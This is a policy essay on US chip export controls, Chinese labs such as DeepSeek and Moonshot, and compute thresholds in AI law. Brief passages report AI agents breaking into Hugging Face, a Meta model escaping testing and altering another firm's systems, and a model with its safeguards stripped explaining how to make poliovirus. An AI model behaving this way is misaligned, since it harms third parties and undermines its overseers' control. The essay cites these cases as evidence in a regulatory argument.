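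DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to their model designs and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data. His remarks support both sides of the debate over export controls. The chip shortage gave him a strong reason to economise, as the critics said, but by his account the controls also hurt his company.

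Amodei argued that V3 was cheap because all training was getting cheaper. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it was compared with were developed, and he judged it about a factor of two behind them, so by his estimate it should have cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that meant $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million.

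He also thought DeepSeek's chips showed that the controls were working. Some were types that Washington hadn't yet banned, some had reached China before a ban, and some were probably smuggled. He reasoned that without controls, all of DeepSeek's chips would have been H100s. Lennart Heim of RAND stressed that controls take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own. Gregory Allen of CSIS blamed the weak first version of the rules for letting Nvidia sell the H800 legally.

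Huang wanted to sell more chips and Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so neither was a neutral judge. They were also partly talking about different rules. V3 is good evidence against the 2022 limit on links between chips, because DeepSeek's engineers largely overcame slow links. But BIS had replaced that limit with a stricter rule in October 2023, before DeepSeek released V3, and a model trained on H800s is weak evidence about the newer rule.

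### The H20 and the H200

The stricter rule left Chinese companies with the H20, which is slow at training models but has fast memory that makes it good at running them. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China.

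In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, and BIS wrote the conditions into its rules in January 2026. Officials who favoured sales argued, much as Huang did, that Chinese companies would have less reason to support Huawei if they could buy from Nvidia. Feith (2026) objected that the H200 is far beyond anything China can make in quantity.

Chinese companies could also get chips through foreign subsidiaries. Feith told senators that the administration seems to have opened a gap when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025. Chinese firms still couldn't buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, for use in China, but on his reading their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) rejects this interpretation and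 dates the licence requirement for such subsidiaries to November 2023. Officials issued the guidance only after a year in which some companies had apparently bought the chips.

| Period | Nvidia chips for use in China | Chips for a foreign subsidiary | Renting chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 and weaker | Up to H100 | Open |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 and weaker | H20 and weaker | Open |
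| April to July 2025 | H20 blocked | Blackwell from May, legality disputed | Open |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 with a licence | Blackwell, legality disputed | Open |
| January to November 2026 | H20 and H200 with a licence | Blackwell disputed until 31 May, then clearly needing a licence | Open |
| From 19 November 2026 | H20 and H200 with a licence | Licence needed | Limited |

"Open" in the table means open in practice, since BIS now disputes whether some past arrangements were legal. The controls changed often, so it is hard to match a model to the rule that shaped it. The work of a laboratory that began planning in early 2025 and released its model in mid-2026 would have spanned four rows of the table.

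### The chips behind DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Evidence about the chips used for more recent models comes mostly from American officials and unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that such smuggling seemed far-fetched.

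V4's size doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about 3.3 times the figure for V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the run would take about 9.3 million H800-hours, which is six months on the 2,048 chips used for V3 or less than six weeks on 10,000. If DeepSeek had anything like the 50,000 Hopper chips in the report, it could have trained V4 without Blackwells.

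American officials have made more definite claims about Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios wrote on X in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that getting these chips also meant evading China's own import controls. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that The Information later reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in K3's development.

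K3's size makes these claims more plausible. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4, pretraining would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, at six operations per active weight per token. That is roughly 20 million H800-hours at V3's speed. About 4,000 B300s could do this in three months. Moonshot could have used the older H800s instead, but it would have needed about 9,000 of them, and it was a much smaller company than Alibaba when Nvidia could still sell them.

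*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

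This deal can't explain K3, which Moonshot had already released. At eight chips a server, it would also have provided only 256 B300s, which would take about four years to complete a training run of K3's size. But if the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of chip scarcity. Bloomberg estimated the rent at about 350% above the American rate, which a company with enough chips wouldn't pay.

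### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies had rented chips abroad for years. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In June 2026 Feith told senators that officials had acknowledged this gap in export controls for years without closing it.

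The new rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. As Morrison Foerster explains, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on these data centres wanting to buy the next generation of chips.

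Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in all five countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked buildings.

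At the speed of the V3 run, 750 H100s could train V3 in about five months, V4 in about 17 months and a model of K3's assumed size in three years. A Chinese laboratory could therefore stay under the limit and train a model of late-2024 size, but not a new flagship on a competitive schedule. The limit hinders running models much less. A copy of K3 needs only eight B300s, and copies don't have to exchange data, so a company could spread them over many unconnected data centres. This difference fits the rule's stated aim, which CyberScoop quotes as making it harder for these companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models".

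The legal status of past rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about them as contestable. If Feith was right that the government had never addressed remote access, Moonshot may not have broken any export rule by using chips in Thailand, although buying GB300 servers would have required a licence.

Companies reacted quickly. By 26 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At published rents of $3 to $7 an hour for a B300, $150 million would buy 21 million to 50 million hours. A training run of K3's assumed size would take about 9 million hours, so the cancelled deal would have covered at least two such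 runs.

The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with Moonshot's plans, that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. According to Cornelißen, Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of strong open models, and each one came out three months behind the frontier. If it released a model every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release, and would average six. If it released one every twelve months, the lag would grow to fifteen months and average nine. The delay would therefore matter even if each model were still only three months behind when it came out.

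### Predictions and results

Critics of the controls correctly expected Chinese laboratories to stay close to the frontier, but the reasons the laboratories did so only partly support the critics' argument. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the laboratories had kept up, probably through a combination of efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas computing power, distillation and other factors. The efficient models support the idea that scarcity produces ingenuity, but smuggling chips and renting computing power overseas show only that laboratories could get around the controls.

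Chan thinks that scarcity made efficiency more central to Chinese research. Moonshot, for example, redesigned the parts of its models that use the most memory and trained a version of Kimi K2 to work with four-bit weights. American labs and chipmakers are also working on low-precision formats, but with less urgency.

Huang expected the controls to help Chinese chipmakers, and he has been partly right. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023, according to figures Chan cited. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. But estimates Feith cited put Huawei's total output at the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. The two figures are compatible if each Huawei chip is 8% to 21% as powerful as a B300, which roughly matches Feith's separate estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five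 to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. China is making many more chips than before, but still too few to replace Nvidia's at the frontier.

The controls' contribution to that growth is uncertain. Chan believes they pushed Chinese officials to make chips a national priority and may speed up the industry's growth in the long run. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that Beijing's drive for self-reliance began before the restrictions. His examples show that China might have built up its chip industry anyway, but not that it would have done so as fast. Few Chinese AI companies would have risked buying Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia.

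Amodei predicted that cheaper training would lead companies to use more chips, and later evidence strongly supports him. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4 as for V3. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, investors again questioned Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but analysts still expected demand for computing power to keep rising (Liu, 2026, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*). Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

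Supporters of the controls also expected China to fall further behind as its stock of older chips became inadequate. This hadn't happened by November 2026, when the newly released Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best public model. Supporters can answer that the controls hadn't really restricted Chinese laboratories, which were renting and smuggling Blackwells. That is plausible, but it weakens Amodei's 2025 claim that DeepSeek's mixture of chips showed the controls working and loopholes closing. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot had obtained better chips by 2026 than DeepSeek used for V3.

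The November rule is therefore the best test so far of what supporters predicted. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes a bleak outlook for Chinese developers, but most early reports mix the effects of losing chips with those of losing distillation. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, and the new rule had been in force for only a week when The Business Times reported the delay. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine, but they were considering the loss of distillation, not of chips. Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, uses the same nine-month figure in its headline for the combined pressure.

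Moonshot's forecast is the clearest evidence about chips alone, but it comes from unnamed people and describes something that hasn't happened yet. These sources could have been exaggerating to influence BIS, which is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. However, Moonshot plans to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, and a warning about late products wouldn't help it attract investors.

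### Evidence that fits neither side

V4 seems to have taken less compute to train than Amodei's trend predicts. If the compute needed for a given quality falls fourfold a year, it should have fallen by a factor of about 2.7 in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and V4, but Epoch's estimates imply a factor of nearly seven. Critics could attribute the difference to efficiency that chip scarcity forced on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies could have adopted many of them. Distillation could also account for the difference. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers, partly to offset the chip curbs. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative, and a large error in it could explain much of the difference.

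Uncertainty about China's chip supply is a bigger problem for both explanations. The smuggling estimate Feith cited ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. If the true number is near the low end, Chinese laboratories achieved a lot with few chips, as critics say. If it is near the high end, they had far more computing power than the controls allowed, and the quality of their models is more evidence of poor enforcement than of ingenuity.

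Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed it again, and no H200s had arrived by April 2026, four months after Trump approved them. One reason is that Beijing wants laboratories to depend on Huawei. Feith suggests that some in Beijing may also be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips elsewhere. Neither side of the debate over export controls expected Beijing to turn chips away. Huang assumed that Chinese companies would buy American chips if Washington let them, and the case for tighter controls assumes that China will take every chip it can get. The shortage that Moonshot and DeepSeek complain about is therefore partly Beijing's choice, and relaxing American controls might relieve it less than either side assumed.

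## Whether compute thresholds and frontier rules still bind

Chip controls limit how much training a rival can do. Frontier rules use the amount of training compute to decide which developers have legal duties, so a company that downloads a finished model can avoid the training that would bring it under those rules. Compute thresholds have other weaknesses, and some would remain even if every developer kept its weights private.

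### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model carries no such risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

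The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and the Commission treats uploading weights to a public download site as doing so. Developers of open models have a partial exemption. They needn't write technical documentation for regulators and business users, or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk or lack a free and open licence. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence with extra terms for large users doesn't qualify. Kimi K3 would probably be excluded on both grounds.

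Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. The guidelines describe how the Commission will apply the Act, and a court could read it differently.

The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the models, because developers can't easily monitor them afterward.

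California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the law's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, that much compute on such a model. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

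Those large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the National Law Review. Smaller frontier developers publish only a short report on each model. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, but the law does not forbid it to publish the weights.

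*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach on the grounds that companies know most about the technology. The state lets them design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials ways to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write stricter rules.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million tier. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

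### A company that downloads its way under the line

Suppose a software company with offices in Berlin and San Francisco downloads an open-weight model from a developer in Hangzhou. The developer trained the model with just over 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the European presumption. The company then uses another 10^24 operations to make the model good at reviewing contracts. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, this would take roughly 900,000 chip-hours on H800s and cost a little under $2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

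| Law | The company | The developer in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not a model provider, because it added 10% and the test is one third | Full systemic-risk duties, and a representative in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No duties, because the finished model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations, 11% of the threshold | No duties, at 10% of the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duties, for the same reason | No duties, for the same reason |

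In Europe the company still has the duties of any business that sells an AI product, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. But by downloading a model instead of doing all 1.1 × 10^25 operations itself, it avoided having to test for systemic risks and report to the Commission. Downloading made no difference to its duties under California's SB 53, because a company that trained the whole model in San Francisco would have had none either.

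The European law formally applies to the developer, and the Commission could fine a developer that ignored it or order the model withdrawn. But a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, and withdrawing the model wouldn't delete the copy in Berlin. If the developer had clearly barred European use, the guidelines would treat the Berlin company as the model's provider because it brought the model to the European market, and the Berlin company would then be responsible for the model.

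The European test is a proportion of the base model's training compute, so a bigger base model allows more unregulated training. Kimi K3 probably took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to pretrain, so a company could add almost 7 × 10^24 operations without becoming a provider, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3.

Companies that do a lot of post-training will, however, exceed the European limit of one-third of the base model's training compute. Only about a quarter of the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2 came from its Kimi base, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base had, or nine times the limit. As developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, more of those who start from a downloaded model will exceed the limit.

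California's definitions leave a different gap. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and an American company adds 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither of them used 10^26 operations, so under the statute's wording the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish anything about it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for modified models. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it would have covered fine-tuned versions of an already covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill wouldn't have covered the contract-reviewing model, because that model's base was far below the bill's threshold.

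### Weaknesses that have nothing to do with open release

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also includes data on how Anthropic's models had improved. Anthropic clarified that the compute figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

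Claude is a closed model, so open release can't be the reason it falls below California's threshold. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but SB 53 requires reports only on the models that exceed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post stressed the word "most". Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

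The known figures for other models are also low. The open models below and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 all fall short of 10^26.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training compute | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Open | 2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |

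The compute figures for K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 cover only pretraining, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls just below the EU's compute threshold, so the EU may require DeepSeek to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, even though CAISI judged the model about as capable as GPT-5.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, close to the total for the contract-reviewing model.

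To keep catching models of the same ability, lawmakers would therefore have to cut the threshold to a tenth every 15 months at Ho's rate, or every 20 months at the fourfold yearly rate that Amodei estimated in 2025. The gain between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 implies a cut of that size every ten months. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* put the gain for developers who are catching up at about sixtyfold a year, which would mean a cut about every seven months. A critic replied that the estimate relied on early models whose developers had made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute, so comparing later models with them makes progress look faster than it is.

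The Commission can itself change the European compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Even if a threshold were revised every year, it would drift by a factor of six between revisions at Ho's rate.

A falling threshold matters less if lawmakers want to regulate the leading companies. Those companies could use less compute each year and still be the ones lawmakers want to regulate, and a revenue test would identify most of them. But SB 53 is about catastrophic harm, and a model behind the frontier can still help with a biological weapon. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the law anticipates future risks from smaller systems and recommends further legislation.

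The incident that did most to discredit SB 53 in 2026 also involved closed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower compute threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem, which was how lawmakers had defined a serious incident.

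Open release does make these failures harder to repair. Lawmakers who notice a gap can order the developer of a closed model to add safeguards or switch it off, but rules for a published model would have to cover copies that thousands of people already have.

### Compute as a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this and still want to use compute to choose which models deserve a closer look, then decide what to do about each one by other means. Özcan and colleagues reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, which is more than any agency could test. Very few of them took 10^25 operations to train. At the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, that much training would occupy 16,000 H100s for about three weeks.

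California's criteria for revising its definitions show why compute appeals to lawmakers. The California Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two, since a developer can calculate it in advance.

Outsiders struggle to verify whether a model crosses a compute threshold when the developer is foreign and publishes only the weights. Nobody can work out the training compute from the file, and the estimate for Kimi K3 depends on a guess about how much text Moonshot used. But anyone with the file can count the weights. They can also measure a published base model's pretraining loss, a score for how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

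Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use this loss to agree on common limits. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has happened. It would still be a useful second filter for open models, because officials could check it without the developer's help.

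Washington is currently debating where to set the compute threshold for frontier rules. In October, a federal safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks wrote that the bill as drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use about a hundred times more compute than the threshold, roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

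Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison. Most of Anthropic's recent models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they exceeded it at all. But Sacks had a good point about startups, many of which can afford a run of 10^25 operations. At B300 rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, such a run costs roughly $9 million to $13 million, and that price will fall.

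How much a low compute threshold burdens small developers depends on what happens to models that cross it. If crossing it meant waiting months for a licence, a low threshold would favour rich laboratories. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A startup whose model fell far below those limits would need only an inexpensive way to show it. A low threshold followed by a quick test would miss fewer dangerous models than a high threshold, and most developers whose models were flagged by mistake would only have to run that test.

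### Testing every strong model

The main alternative to a compute threshold is to test what models can do and apply the same rules to all the strong ones, whoever made them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example of why a developer's choice to publish a model's weights shouldn't decide how strictly it is reviewed. In testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to review the closed version more strictly than the open one, which Meta can't switch off once it is released.

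Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body to do the testing, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would design the tests and work with government agencies and national laboratories on dangers to national security. According to Clark, the tests would also help define frontier models by their abilities instead of the computing power used to train them. AI laboratories would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement would become law once the tests had proved reliable.

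The proposed Great American AI Act would give CAISI the central role. Just Security reports that CAISI would run a network of approved auditors, who would do the testing. This would suit CAISI, which has tested several Chinese models but would have much more work under mandatory review. It would also place safety decisions inside the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes Anthropic's draft as making Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Commerce also enforces the chip controls and used an export order against Anthropic in June, so foreign developers might doubt that its safety judgements were only about safety. An industry body would have a different problem, since the large closed laboratories would probably pay for it and sit on its board.

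California is moving towards required testing as well. In November the state published recommendations that officials set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on them with the legislature in January. Federal bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, were also under discussion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

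Just Security's proposal to make market access depend on tests would apply to foreign developers. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and officials could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. China already screens every public AI service, foreign or domestic, before launch, though mainly for political content.

The method would put some pressure on Moonshot, which could lose income from K3's licence if large American hosting companies couldn't serve the model until it passed. A developer that lets anyone host its model for free would lose less.

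Critics object that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. In an experiment MacCarthy describes, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This reply is weak because closed models are fine-tuned on the developer's computers, where the developer can check for attempts to defeat the safeguards, and a distilled copy is usually less capable than the original.

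A better reply is to test open models with safeguards such as refusal training removed, to measure what the models can do for someone determined to misuse them. Testers could give closed models credit for safeguards that the developer controls. A closed model might then pass while an equally capable open one fails, which is the commercial advantage that critics of Anthropic suspect. But the open model does carry more risk, so the rule would be defensible if officials published the tests and the pass mark.

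Testing a model by itself can also miss risks that come from the software around it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall (2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*) that much of the danger lies in the programs that let a model run code and open files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face wants evaluators to assess the whole system, including an agent's permissions. That would point towards regulating the companies that deploy open models, since regulators often have authority over them even when they have none over the developer.

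### A file that is already online

Testers need no permission to examine a published model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, but by then anyone else could do the same. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, so a 30-day review starting at launch would have ended after the weights were public unless Moonshot had agreed to wait. A dangerous open model is easy to stop only before publication, and only the developer or its own government can do that.

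MacCarthy argues that a failed test could still have consequences. Most people get open models through Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and those companies are subject to American law. One objection, which Amodei has also raised, is that a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw guns even though criminals still get them, and that pushing a dangerous model underground would make it harder to use.

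Restricting a model through the companies that supply it works better for some users than others. A company that sells access to K3 knows which model it is running and could stop the same day. Hugging Face could delete the file, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies, and others could get it from a Chinese site. A cloud provider that rents out a bare server usually doesn't know what the customer runs on it, and to find out it would have to inspect customers' files or make them declare their models. Someone using a small model on a gaming computer at home needs none of these companies.

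Modified copies make enforcement even harder. A host can recognise an exact file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. The volunteer's 2.5-bit version of Kimi K3 consists of different files but keeps most of the model's abilities. Officials would have to rule on whole families of models, and Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Controls on hosts have the same limitation. They would mostly affect ordinary businesses, because a criminal group could rent the one server it needs in another country. They would still help with accidents, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous even when an honest company runs it.

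Testing an open model after its release can also give defenders warning. They learned from the UK AI Security Institute's comparisons how soon closed models' hacking abilities were likely to reach anyone with a server. Testing a new open model quickly would also help them decide which flaws to repair first.

California's proposed emergency power shows the limits of a law written for closed models. Companies would need a tested way to shut down their models, and the state could order them to use it. OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers. An open-weight developer could switch off its own service, but copies elsewhere would keep running. Requiring a shutdown that worked on every copy would in effect forbid covered companies to publish weights, while requiring a company to stop only its own service would leave the other copies of an open model in use.

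MacCarthy thinks only cooperation with China can deal with hosts and developers outside American jurisdiction, and that the two countries share an interest in preventing cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Just Security suggests a neutral international testing agency whose results both governments would accept. That would solve the timing problem if Beijing made its developers wait for the results before publishing. MacCarthy also argues that the United States weakens its position by leaving open models out of its voluntary review, since it can hardly ask Moonshot to submit to tests that Meta can skip.

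## Whether export law can reach published weights

A government can't recall a published model, but it could try to stop its own companies from publishing strong ones. In the United States, the obvious tool is export law, because a developer that posts a file on a public website also sends it abroad. The US government placed export controls on model weights in January 2025 and on access to two models in June 2026, but neither set of controls covered published weights.

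### The control of January 2025

The Commerce Department keeps a numbered list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, would normally refuse a licence to export these weights, but companies based in 18 allied countries could receive them without one if they met security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over foreign closed models trained on chips made with American technology. The rule covered only the weight files, so customers abroad could still use the models over the internet.

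Open-weight models were exempt because the export rules have long excluded anything "published". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that an item is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and that posting it on a public website is enough. BIS can't require a licence for a published item. A model that anyone can download from Hugging Face would normally count as published. LLaMA probably didn't in February 2023, when Meta offered it only to approved researchers. Kimi K3 is a harder case because its licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate first.

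Officials could have written an exception to that principle for AI. They gave several reasons for not doing so:

- They knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- They judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones.
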